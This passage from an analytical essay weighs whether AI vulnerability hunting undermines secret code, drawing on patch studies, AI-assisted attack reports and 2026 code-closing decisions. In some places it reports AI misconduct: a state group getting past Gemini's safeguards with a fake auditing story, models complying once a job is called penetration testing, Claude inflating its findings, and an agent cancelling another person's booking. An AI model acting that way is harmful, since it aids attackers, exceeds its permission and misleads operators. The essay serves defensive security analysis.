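If two teams found 40 and 30 flaws in the Cubby's software and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 120, including 60 that neither team had found. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two teams using the same model would probably find many of the same flaws and miss the same ones, so the overlap between their lists would be too high and the estimate too low.

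None of the searches described here meets these conditions. Zheng and colleagues came closest in method, because they searched for the same 20 flaws with and without source code. But all their programs were open-source, so they tested the effect of hiding code, not the condition of code that has been private for years. Glasswing's partners have the private code, public code and shared model that a proper comparison needs, but they would have to agree to publish results for each program, which few companies would want to do.

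### Getting from a flaw to a fix

Anthropic's figures provide some evidence against another assumption in the case against secrecy, that owners of private code are slower to repair it. In three weeks, customers of its product Claude Security used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, at a time when maintainers had fixed only 97 of the open-source flaws on Anthropic's dashboard. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually had to go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. But companies that buy a security scanner are probably more diligent than most, and the figure doesn't measure whether their users installed the patches.

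Open-source repairs needn't be slow either. Cornelißen's small project has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. The project checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it, which limits how many it can send.

Models can both find flaws and write patches, but the patches aren't reliable yet. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), from the password-manager company 1Password, describes a test on six recently disclosed flaws in open-source software, including Linux and Chrome. The company had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each write 540 patches per flaw, then discarded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix, leaving 6,080 patches.

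| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---:|
| Fixed the flaw and left the program's behaviour substantially unchanged | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed something unrelated | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67 percent to be clean fixes. The shortfall was partly because they deliberately gave the models some wrong information, of the kind a hurried developer might give. The models fixed 31 percent cleanly when they had only correct information, and 15 percent when they had wrong information about the cause or the remedy.

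More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were fragile, meaning they blocked the known attack but left the dangerous part of the program in place. A fragile patch for the Cubby would reject the forty-digit entry that the tinkerer reported but still accept fifty digits.

An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. If one patch in four is good, a good patch costs about $10, not counting the work of identifying it. A patch that silently rejects valid input might pass a quick test and then lock residents out of their parcels.

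The test was difficult because 1Password picked flaws whose real fixes needed changes in several places, which is harder than adding a missing length check. Success varied a lot between programs. After publication, critics told the company that its restrictions, such as default settings and cost limits, may have lowered the models' success rate. More capable models have come out since.

### Whether the flaws will run out

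If owners keep finding and fixing flaws, they might eventually have few left to hide, and losing secrecy would matter much less. The article on WeLiveSecurity makes the optimistic case. People could never have checked all the software of the past 30 years, but AI might, and makers can run the same models on new programs before releasing them. After that, only better models would find new flaws. The article says this may be "misplaced optimism".

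Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They compare language models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security specialists had feared, but developers now rely on them to protect important software.

The same WeLiveSecurity article contains evidence that software flaws aren't close to running out. Yan Shoshitaishvili and a group of undergraduates at Arizona State University tried to match the 479 flaws that Mythos had reportedly found in the Linux kernel. They found about 300 using older GPT models, about 600 with a better-organised search, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of past flaws. The last improvement added about 400 flaws, far more than it should have if the kernel had been running out of them. Some of the thousand may be false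 alarms, because the team couldn't investigate and report flaws as fast as it found them.

The results for Firefox were similar. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws when it tested Mythos Preview on version 150 as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

Both sides could be partly right. In Anderson's model the flaws never run out, but each one takes longer to find than the one before, so an AI model with a fixed budget could stop finding flaws in a program until a better model became available. Anthropic's duplicates may be an early sign of this. However, an AI model can also report one flaw twice because it causes trouble in two places.

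To find out, an owner could search a program, fix every flaw found, and repeat the search with the same model every few months. If the number of new flaws found falls and stays low, the flaws that model can find are running out. The owner would have to search new code separately, because programmers keep adding features and, as 1Password found, a patch can introduce a new flaw.

Provos thinks that owners who rely on patching will fall behind attackers anyway, because anyone with money can buy more searching for flaws, but the time it takes to install fixes hasn't shrunk. Provos would rather limit what an intruder can do with any flaw, by blocking outgoing connections that a server doesn't need, allowing only approved programs to run, and requiring a physical key to log in. In Provos's own analysis of publicly disclosed breaches, three such controls would have impeded about 65 percent. These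 controls come closer to blocking attackers than to just slowing them down, and they work the same way whether or not the attacker has read the code.

Even if the optimists are right, flaws would run out only in the newest version of each program, and a locker whose software nobody has updated since 2019 would still have them.

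## Attacks seen in the world

If language models have removed the protection that secrecy gave software, attackers should by now be breaking into products they couldn't understand before. Investigators have published many reports of AI-assisted attacks since 2025. In each case, it matters whether the attacker was a state, because states often had the resources to analyse secret software without AI. It also matters whether the AI helped the attacker understand a secret or unfamiliar system, which weakens obscurity directly, or only sped up familiar techniques, which would be just as useful against a system with no secrets.

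| Case | Was the attacker a state? | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | No | Sped up known techniques |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Yes, according to Anthropic | Applied mostly known techniques to unfamiliar networks |
| Break-ins through company firewalls, 2026 | Apparently not | Sped up known techniques |
| Flaw in an open-source administration tool, 2026 | No | Probably found a new flaw in published code |
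| Research on router software, 2026 | Probably | Helped to study a device's internal code, with no reported result |
| Attacks with the free tool ARTEX, 2026 | Some were | Sped up known techniques, often against neglected systems |
| Siemens industrial controllers, 2026 | Not stated | Turned public information into working tools |

Only the router research clearly matches what the case against secrecy predicts, and there Google saw people asking questions rather than breaking in.

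### Two campaigns in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent looked for weak remote-access systems, collected passwords and read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. The demands were sometimes more than $500,000. The agent let one person do work that had usually taken a gang, but none of that work depended on understanding secret software.

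The same report described someone who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller seemed unable to write or fix the difficult parts without Claude. This is a good example of Schneier's gap between skill and ability, although the ransomware's methods were already known.

Anthropic's second report, in November 2025, described a group that the company believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

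The model explored networks it had never seen, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit those it found, much as models later did on AISI's simulated networks. But it relied mainly on ordinary open-source hacking tools. A state already employs people who can explore a network, and the model saved them time.

### New flaws, in published code and in routers

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a stronger example, in which a group of criminals planned to attack many organisations at once with a zero-day. The flaw was in a popular web-based tool for administering computers, and it let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. Google reported the flaw to the tool's makers and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

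The flaw arose because a programmer wrongly assumed that certain requests could be trusted and wrote an exception for them. Fuzzers tend to miss mistakes like this because they don't cause a crash. A language model can compare what the code is supposed to enforce with what the exception allows, and detect the contradiction.

This was the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI, and the attackers were criminals rather than a state. The tool they targeted was open-source, so they could read all of its code. The case therefore supports the Ptaceks' argument that AI makes it worthwhile to search code that nobody had searched closely, but it doesn't show that keeping source code secret no longer protects a product.

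The same report describes a spying case that is more relevant to secret software. A suspected Chinese group that Google calls UNC2814 asked Google's model, Gemini, for help finding flaws in the firmware of TP-Link routers. To get past the model's safeguards, the group told it to act as a security expert and invented a story about auditing a device. The group also studied programs that use a file-transfer protocol developed for the car industry. Its messages mentioned files already extracted from a device, so, like the tinkerer with a Cubby, the group already had access and wanted help with the analysis.

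Google doesn't say whether UNC2814 found a flaw or whether Gemini's answers were any good. A state-backed group could presumably have paid engineers to read router firmware instead. The case therefore shows that attackers want this kind of help, but not that people without a state's resources now get it.

Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send AI models thousands of repetitive requests to analyse published vulnerabilities and check proofs of concept. Google thinks the group could not practically have managed such a large stock of exploits without AI. These flaws were already public, so AI was saving the group labour in attacking systems that had not yet been patched, rather than uncovering secrets.

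### Attackers with little skill

The best-documented attacker with modest skills broke into companies through FortiGate firewalls in early 2026. Amazon's security team, which investigated, said the attacker spoke Russian, was after money, and got in through exposed login pages and weak passwords without needing any flaw in the firewalls. According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI tools then helped the attacker break into several victims' central account systems, steal password databases and try to reach backups. Amazon thought this might be preparation for ransomware.

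Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* reports that the attacker gave a model the details of a victim's network and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach systems that existing tools couldn't get into. A more experienced attacker wouldn't have needed to ask. Yet CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, said that when the attacker met well-defended networks, they "simply moved on to softer targets". AI helped the attacker search more widely for targets but didn't make them much better at getting past strong defences, at least with the models of early 2026.

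Later that year, anyone could download much of this capability in a free program called ARTEX, which connects a language model to hacking tools. Its operator types a goal, and AI agents try to achieve it. A Chinese engineer released it in August 2026 for penetration testing, in which owners invite someone to attack their systems to find weaknesses to fix. The engineer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and removed the original in October, but copies kept circulating, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*.

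The FBI found that some ARTEX attacks took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, and concluded that the program lets people with minimal expertise attack many complicated targets at once. The operators mostly used cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which complied without visible resistance once the operator described the job as penetration testing. Amazon reported that one operation stole access keys to AI models and used them to pay for the search for more keys.

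According to the FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. An attack on the backup service of ConnectWise, a company whose software manages other companies' computers, led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customers. Microsoft attributed that attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes similar attempts by Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, to break into software companies and, through them, their customers. So states use ARTEX too, even though they have better tools.

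Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the program, 1,608 of which were live and open to the public internet. The security company learned how attackers were using their agents by looking inside the attackers' control panels. Operators who leave a control panel open to strangers are probably not highly skilled, which fits the FBI's remark about minimal expertise. However, some of the exposed panels belong to researchers and professional testers, so the total is not a count of criminals.

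ARTEX does especially well against systems that get less attention. The FBI's examples are partner portals, old services, employee applications and programs that business units set up for themselves. Neglect gave these systems a kind of obscurity. A supplier portal from 2014, for example, was protected because skilled attackers had little interest in it, not because anyone chose to hide it. The Ptaceks predicted that cheap agents would end this protection, and the ARTEX attacks are the best evidence so far that they were right.

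Most of these targets run on their owners' servers, where ARTEX makes so many attempts that it triggers alarms. But an alarm protects a server only if someone responds in time, and an organisation whose security staff have gone home may struggle to respond within three hours.

*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covers a September report in which Google found both criminals and states using AI to automate and enlarge their attacks. The title's "nation-state-level reach" is a fair description if it means attacking hundreds of organisations at once. But states can also stay hidden inside one organisation for a year, and noisy AI agents are poorly suited to that.

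### Industrial controllers

A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer that runs part of a factory, power plant or waterworks. It reads sensors and follows a stored program to switch pumps, valves and motors. Engineers communicate with it through an industrial protocol, a set of messaging rules that most office computers never use. Critics of obscurity worry about these controllers more than almost any other product because most attackers don't know the equipment and owners update it slowly.

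Five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a warning about one family of controllers, on 19 August 2026. It covers five product lines, including safety controllers, which are supposed to shut a process down before it becomes dangerous. The attackers were most interested in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. In the notice, the agencies don't name the attackers or say whether they worked for a state.

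The attackers used commercial scanning services to find internet-reachable controllers with old software or weak protection. They had AI write attack scripts from public information, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory, settings and the program that runs the machinery. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools.

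Siemens never published the protocol for outside use, but some outsiders worked it out long before language models and released free software libraries that handle it. The attackers built their scripts on these libraries. Everyone who came later could use one group's analysis, as Kerckhoffs feared would happen with captured codebooks.

The remaining obstacle was that few people know how a controller stores its values or which messages it accepts. Many more know how to attack a website, and a criminal had little reason to spend months learning about controllers. A model can supply most of this knowledge from the manuals and libraries in an afternoon. So AI helped these attackers with an unfamiliar system, but the information it supplied was public.

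This limits what the case proves about rarer equipment. S7 controllers are among the most widely used in the world and have extensive documentation. A model has much less to draw on for a controller that one small firm makes for one kind of kiln. If nobody has published a library for that controller, someone has to work out the protocol from the firmware or recorded messages. No published investigation describes attackers using AI to do that.

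Slow patching increases the danger. The agencies warned that attackers could exploit serious, already known flaws in exposed controllers. Updating a controller may mean stopping a production line, and a failed update may stop it for longer. The notice advises owners to test every update away from live equipment and to check that it works with other companies' products. This advice is sensible, but following it takes time, which is one reason a known flaw can remain usable for years. AI lets attackers exploit such a flaw sooner, but owners still need as long as before to schedule a shutdown.

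Some attacks don't depend on a flaw that can be patched. A controller with no password, or with its default password, carries out correctly formed commands from anyone who can send them. Siemens told Smart Industry in *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs* that the agencies' warning described no new vulnerabilities, only new techniques for exploiting misconfigured or insecurely operated equipment. That is a fair defense of the product, but a town's water pumps are still at risk if they accept commands from the internet.

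An attacker still has to reach the controller, so the agencies' main advice was to take controllers off the internet, separate them from office networks and require passwords. They added that owners may not know their equipment is exposed, because contractors often set up remote connections for maintenance. Disconnection comes close to a hard barrier, because even the best scripts are useless if the attacker can't send them to the controller.

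After that, the attacker has to understand the physical process. Anyone who takes over a Cubby knows what opening a door means, but a controller's memory holds mostly numbers. A 37 might be a temperature, a valve position or a count of empty bottles, and the scripts don't show which. Changing it at random might do nothing, or might trip a safety system that stops the plant. To cause particular damage, an attacker has to know which values matter, how far they can move before an alarm sounds, and what the operators will see on their screens.

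The most famous example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. It too targeted Siemens S7 controllers. It varied the centrifuges' speed harmfully while showing the operators normal readings. To design this attack, its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, needed to know more about the centrifuges than they could have learned from the controllers' code alone.

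The scripts could also disable controllers, a cruder attack that needs less knowledge and may be enough for someone who only wants to interrupt a town's water supply. The agencies also believed that the attackers were using their access to read the controllers and learn about each site, to prepare for changing something later. Such patience is weak evidence of a state's involvement, since a criminal would usually want to be paid sooner.

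Hackers targeting Siemens S7 PLCs have so far mainly carried out reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. In *Cyber chief*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years and blames organisations that bought "tech on the cheap".

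### Warnings and totals

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's explanation that attackers had combined tools such as ARTEX with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The resulting agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But the agency found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

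The NCSC saw forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs, which agents can find in minutes after people have overlooked them for years. This is the most important observation in the official record for the argument about secrecy, because if many attackers had begun to read closed software, one would expect the investigations to turn up unfamiliar flaws in unfamiliar products.

Three weeks earlier the agency's head, Richard Horne, had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were then fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation. The two statements are compatible if the recent attackers mostly used passwords, keys and configuration mistakes rather than the newly discovered flaws.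 Exploits for those flaws may also take time to appear.

On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "Super Intelligence" to mean ARTEX and similar tools. The FBI said attackers had used them since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. People still chose the targets, but the agents typically chained several minor misconfigurations together until they controlled a system. Because the agents move so quickly, the FBI advised organisations to cut off stolen accounts and infected machines automatically and have people review the decision afterwards. The warning gave no incident count and named no victims, as ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out.

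Japan's privacy regulator requires companies to report breaches of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. It received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts the monthly totals below 200 from April to June and at 303 in September. The daily rate rose from about ten in September to about 52 in October. Four of the October breaches affected more than 10 million people each.

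A fivefold rise in a month is too large to dismiss, but the figures count reports, and one attack can produce many. When someone breaks into a cloud provider, every company that kept data there may have to file its own report, and *Double Trouble* says such cases are becoming common. The article also says only that many of the breaches "are thought to" involve AI. However, Xinhua notes that the figures leave out banks and telecommunications companies, so Japan's real total was higher.

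Older statistics help show what was happening before AI could have been responsible. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the average time between a patch's release and the first known exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

| Period of exploitation | Average time to exploit |
|---|---:|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |

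Most of this decline came before language models could write useful exploits, so something else must have caused it. The average also includes zero-days, flaws that attackers exploited before any patch existed, which made up 97 of the 138 flaws in the 2023 sample. It can therefore fall when attackers use more zero-days, even if nobody gets faster at studying patches. It also depends heavily on outliers. Mandiant left out 15 extreme cases from 2023, and with those included the average would have been 47 days. In a laboratory test by Xiao and colleagues, a model triggered patched Windows flaws within hours, which suggests how far the average could fall, but an average like this can't yet show AI's contribution.

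Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, which covers the year to October 2024, found that 20 percent of breaches began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability. Of those cases, 22 percent involved edge devices, such as firewalls and the gateways that let employees connect from home, up from 3 percent a year earlier. Owners had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the edge-device flaws that Verizon tracked, and the median repair took 32 days.

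Most edge devices run closed-source software, and attackers were exploiting it in growing numbers before AI could do much to help. This supports the Ptaceks' view that missing source code only ever slowed attackers down slightly, at least for a valuable product that they can buy and take apart. If so, closed products that were never worth a skilled attacker's time may have more protection to lose to AI.

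### How anyone knows that AI was involved

A break-in rarely leaves proof that a model took part. Google's evidence for the criminals' zero-day was the style of the exploit program, which contained long explanatory comments, tidy textbook formatting and an official-looking severity score that the model had apparently invented. These are good signs that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model discovered the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google claims high confidence in both. It argues that models are good at finding this kind of flaw, a mistaken exception. That makes discovery by a model plausible but doesn't prove it, because human reviewers find such flaws too.

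The firewall attacker's scripts also had "hallmarks of AI generation", but investigators will see these less often as attackers learn to delete them. The S7 notice describes its scripts as AI-generated without explaining how the agencies know. To identify AI agents, the FBI looks at behaviour, such as rapid decisions, instant changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords. Conventional automated programs can also do some of this. ARTEX sometimes includes its own name in the messages it sends, which helps investigators, but the FBI warns that attackers may change or fake such labels.

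AI companies have better evidence because they can read their users' requests, but each company sees only its own customers. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaigns in detail because the attackers used Claude. Google didn't think Gemini had helped with the zero-day, so it had to work from the exploit alone. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a rented server, no AI company sees the requests. The public record therefore overrepresents attackers who used well-monitored American models relative to those who deliberately avoided them. The exposed ARTEX panels partly fill this gap, though they mainly reveal careless operators.

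Many of the investigators also sell security products, including Check Point, Amazon and Wiz. McCarthy and Ramati, who work for Wiz, which has close ties with Google, report "explosive growth" in successful agent attacks over three weeks. They see far more attacks than most people and may well be right, but alarm helps their employer sell its products. The NCSC has nothing to sell, which is a reason to take its calmer account seriously. Another reason is that Amazon admitted its firewall attacker gave up on well-defended networks, which a company hoping to frighten its customers could have left out.

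Totals can rise for several reasons even when the counting is honest. There may be more attackers, or each attacker may reach more victims. One break-in at a supplier can produce dozens of reports. Organisations that have just read an FBI warning look harder at their records and find intrusions they would have missed in the spring. Counts of ARTEX panels have grown for similarly mixed reasons. ThreatRoundup reports 8,427 panels in data collected up to 24 November. About 90 percent of these first appeared after the developer had removed the program, when the publicity was also attracting researchers.

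People also see AI where there is no evidence of it. The FBI published its first ARTEX alert on 13 November 2026, during a run of failures that affected Microsoft's office software, American air traffic and several large banks. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found nothing linking the outages to the program, and officials had not attributed any of them to AI. A few days later, the NSA had trouble with its internal systems during scheduled maintenance.

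## Decisions in 2026 to hide code, publish it or keep a flaw quiet

Software owners had to act before investigators could work out how much AI was helping attackers. In spring 2026, Cal.com, a small software company, and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, decided to hide code they had published for years. Both gave AI as the reason.

### Cal.com and its critics

Cal.com sells scheduling software. In April 2026 its founders moved the commercial version from an open-source licence to a proprietary one. Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* quotes the chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, who compared publishing code to "handing out the blueprint to a bank vault" and thought a hundred times more hackers were now studying the blueprint.

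Good arguments support the decision. Cal.com runs its product on its own servers, so attackers who can't get the source code have no binary to read either, and the company can block attempts to probe the servers from outside. The company also has to check and fix every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that it missed. A Slashdot reader added that AI's mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers, because a failed attack does the attacker very little harm, while a bad fix can open a new hole or lose customers' data.

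Cal.com quoted Huzaifa Ahmad, head of the security firm Hex Security, as saying that open-source applications are "5-10x easier to exploit" than closed ones. The quotation came with no data, but in Anderson's model the figure would put λ between 5 and 10, above the 3 to 5 that Anderson cites for mature systems.

Discourse, which makes forum software used by more than 22,000 communities, replied that it would keep its code open. It pointed out that a web application sends much of its code to every visitor's browser, so attackers can read that part anyway. Closing the rest mostly means fewer defenders can see the whole program.

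Discourse had also used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to search its own code, and fixed 50 security issues in one monthly release. Its agents look at one part of the program at a time and must prove each suspected flaw on a working copy before a person sees it. A full search would cost about $2,000 at list prices, or about $50 through a subscription that Discourse considers heavily subsidised.

Those searches are a good argument for scanning code, but Cal.com can scan its code without publishing it. Publishing code lets outsiders help, and Discourse says hundreds of them have contributed security patches. But Discourse had paused its cash rewards for reported flaws, because AI had made flaws so easy to find that it was hard to judge fairly who should be paid. Discourse says it has seen no evidence in 13 years that publishing its code made it less secure, though most of those years came before models could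 search code well.

Discourse suspects that Cal.com's real reasons were commercial. A rival can copy open code and sell the same service at half the price, users complain about decisions they dislike, and investors ask why the company gives its product away. Several Slashdot readers thought the same. Pumfleet denied this and said that the decision was "entirely around the vulnerability that open source introduces" and that Cal.com would reopen the code if the situation changed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Discourse has a commercial interest too, since openness helps to sell its product. Even if a company hides its code for commercial reasons, hiding it may still make the company safer.

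Cal.com's decision to close its code protects the commercial product little at first, and more as that product diverges from the code already public. The company still publishes Cal.diy, a version for hobbyists, and people can keep the code it released earlier. An attacker can study these public copies to learn about any code the commercial product shares with them. If Cal.com rewrote a fifth of its code each year (an invented figure), 0.8³, or about 51 percent, would still match the last public version after three years.

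### NHS England's order

On 29 April 2026, NHS England told its staff to make every code repository private by default by 11 May. A repository is an online store for a program's code and the history of its changes. Teams that wanted to keep a repository public had until 6 May to ask for an exemption. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) reports that the order named Mythos as an example of the models that had raised the risk.

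A spokesperson called the restriction temporary. Saif Abed, a cybersecurity adviser, thought it sensible as a temporary step but expected NHS England to follow it with a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan.

The order came after the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit that had used Mythos through early access, found and reported vulnerabilities in open-source NHS software. Its director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, told HSJ (2026), a health-service trade publication, that services used by the public "could be seriously affected" if somebody exploited the flaws. But Harbuz also said that restricting access to the code "will not improve security". Harbuz had more reason than most people to fear what Mythos could find, so this objection is harder to dismiss than one from a campaigner who thinks the danger is hype.

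NHS sources said that very few of the hundreds of repositories held anything remotely sensitive, according to *NHS to close-source GitHub repos over AI, security concerns* (Jones, 2026). Many contained documentation or internal tools, such as web apps for managing clinic times. NHS England didn't say which threats worried it most or when the restriction would end.

NHS England may also have been losing interest in open source before Mythos existed. Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025) reported in December that the organisation had taken down its open source policy. A spokesperson described the removal as part of a regular clean-up.

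### The government's test for closing code

On 14 May the Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for British government software, and the science and technology department published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It recommends that public bodies keep code open by default and close it only in particular cases. It rejects NHS England's approach, though it doesn't mention NHS England.

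A team that wants to close some code has to write a short threat model, which must state:

1. who the attacker is;
2. what publication would give that attacker;
3. how this could realistically lead to harm.

Each exception should be narrow and expire unless somebody approves it again. To qualify for one, a system must have a named owner, a way for outsiders to report flaws, deadlines for patches, and no passwords or keys in the code. If a team can't maintain a system safely, GDS wants it to repair or retire the system rather than hide the code.

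A web app for clinic times would probably fail this test. Its likely attacker might be a ransomware gang, which could learn most of what it needs by using the app and may already have a copy of the code. A program that checks for fraudulent claims could pass. If it ignores claims below a certain amount, publishing that amount would let fraudsters keep their claims below it.

The guidance accepts that source code helps attackers "modestly" and that AI may increase this help, but it gives no measurements. It also claims that slow repairs matter more, citing user research that it doesn't describe. So the second part of the test depends on the kind of estimate that Swire's critics thought defenders would get wrong. Having to renew each exception helps, because a team must reconsider its estimate as models improve.

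### What happened after the guidance

NHS England carried on closing repositories. Eden (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from open source*, counted nearly 200 closed by mid-May. Eden used to run open-technology policy for the health service and strongly opposes the order to close them. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), an article by Sal Kimmich and Simon John, reports other counts above 850.

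In November, *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) found no sign of a reversal. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for public bodies to publish their code. Four NHS-related organisations had withdrawn at least 152 repositories since the beginning of September, and about a third of their repositories since May. These included code for vaccination and screening services, and programs that produce health statistics. The count covers everything that has disappeared from its old public address, so teams may have moved or retired some of these projects for ordinary reasons.

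Other departments followed the guidance. Stevens (2026), in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source*, explains that the housing ministry opened the code of the system it uses to manage Homes for Ukraine data, while still allowing exceptions for security. The same policy thus led to opposite decisions in the same year. OpenSSF blames inconsistent enforcement, since NHS England has a good deal of independence from the offices that set digital standards.

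Neither side has published evidence that the closures prevented a break-in or caused one. The NHS case shows that a temporary closure can outlast the emergency. GDS had warned that this could happen, because private code gradually falls below the standard needed for publication and becomes harder to release again.

### What closing a repository can still protect

The effect of hiding code depends on who already has a copy and where the program runs, but people on both sides often argue as if it were always the same.

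Making a repository private doesn't remove copies that other people have already made. List (2026) reports in *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)* that a campaigner called Jonty has catalogued the repositories that British public bodies withdrew, and has kept copies of them. List found mostly website code and data analysis in them rather than state secrets. An attacker can still get the NHS code of April 2026, and any unfixed flaw in it is as easy to find as before.

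Closing a repository does hide later changes, which can be useful because attackers can learn from a public fix where the flaw was. Roi Nisimi has studied fixes that programmers add to the public development version of a program but leave out of the versions people install. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, he discusses how to find these gaps, which used to be very hard and is now very easy. An owner who publishes fixes therefore has to release them to users quickly too. Closing the repository hides a fix for a while, but the installed versions remain just as vulnerable.

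Code that its owner has never published is safer. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects organisations to have AI write many small programs for their own use. Attackers generally won't have a copy to analyse unless somebody uploads the program to a shared library. But if the owner sells the program, every customer gets the binary, which models can analyse.

When a program runs only on a server, an attacker has to learn about it by using it, which can be enough to find a flaw. Schneier (2026) quotes the story of Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him to the top. Without seeing the server's code, the agent discovered that the booking service never checked whether users were allowed to cancel other people's reservations. It tested this by removing the person in first place. A flaw that appears only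 after a rare sequence of requests would be harder to find this way, and the owner would have more chances to notice the search.

Some code also contains passwords or keys, although GDS tells teams never to put them in any repository, public or private. *Researchers 'god-tier' flaws and leaked credentials in UK government's open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) reported in November that the security company ControlPlane had found leaked credentials in public government code. This is the best argument for checking code before publishing it. Making the repository private after a leak doesn't fix the problem, because somebody may already have copied the password, so the owner has to change it.

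### How long private code stays private

In May 2026, thieves took about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. GitHub stores code for other organisations, including NHS England, so it has more experience than most companies in keeping repositories private. The theft suggests that an ordinary company shouldn't count on keeping every copy of its code secret.

One theft doesn't reveal how often this happens, but simple arithmetic shows why even a small risk matters. If the chance of a leak is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance that the code is still secret after *n* years is

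(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

Suppose *p* is 5 percent, an invented figure. The code then has a 77 percent chance of staying secret for five years, but only a 49 percent chance of lasting 14 years, the time the MIFARE Classic's cipher stayed undisclosed. Every contractor or supplier with a copy raises *p*. The owner may also never hear of a leak, and so would still believe the code was secret.

AI makes stolen code more useful because a thief with 3,800 repositories no longer needs a large staff to read them. At the prices Discourse reports, searching 3,800 programs the size of Discourse would cost between $190,000 and $7.6 million, and most repositories are probably much smaller. The thief could also start with the few that handle passwords or payments.

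Cal.com's protection depends on attackers having no copy of its code, so a theft would hurt it more than it would hurt the Cubby's makers, who already hand out their binary with every locker. The sensible course is to hide server code if there is a reason to, but repair it as though someone will eventually publish it.

### Keeping a flaw quiet until the fix is ready

Open-source projects keep secrets too. When someone reports a serious flaw, the maintainers usually put it under embargo, meaning everyone who knows about it keeps quiet until a fix is ready. They write the fix in private, may warn selected users, and then publish the fix with a description of the flaw. The security team for the programming language OCaml normally allows 90 days, according to the team's description of its process.

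An embargo hides the flaw rather than the program. It works only if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw before the fix comes out. Madhavapeddy (2026) argues in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that this is no longer a safe assumption.

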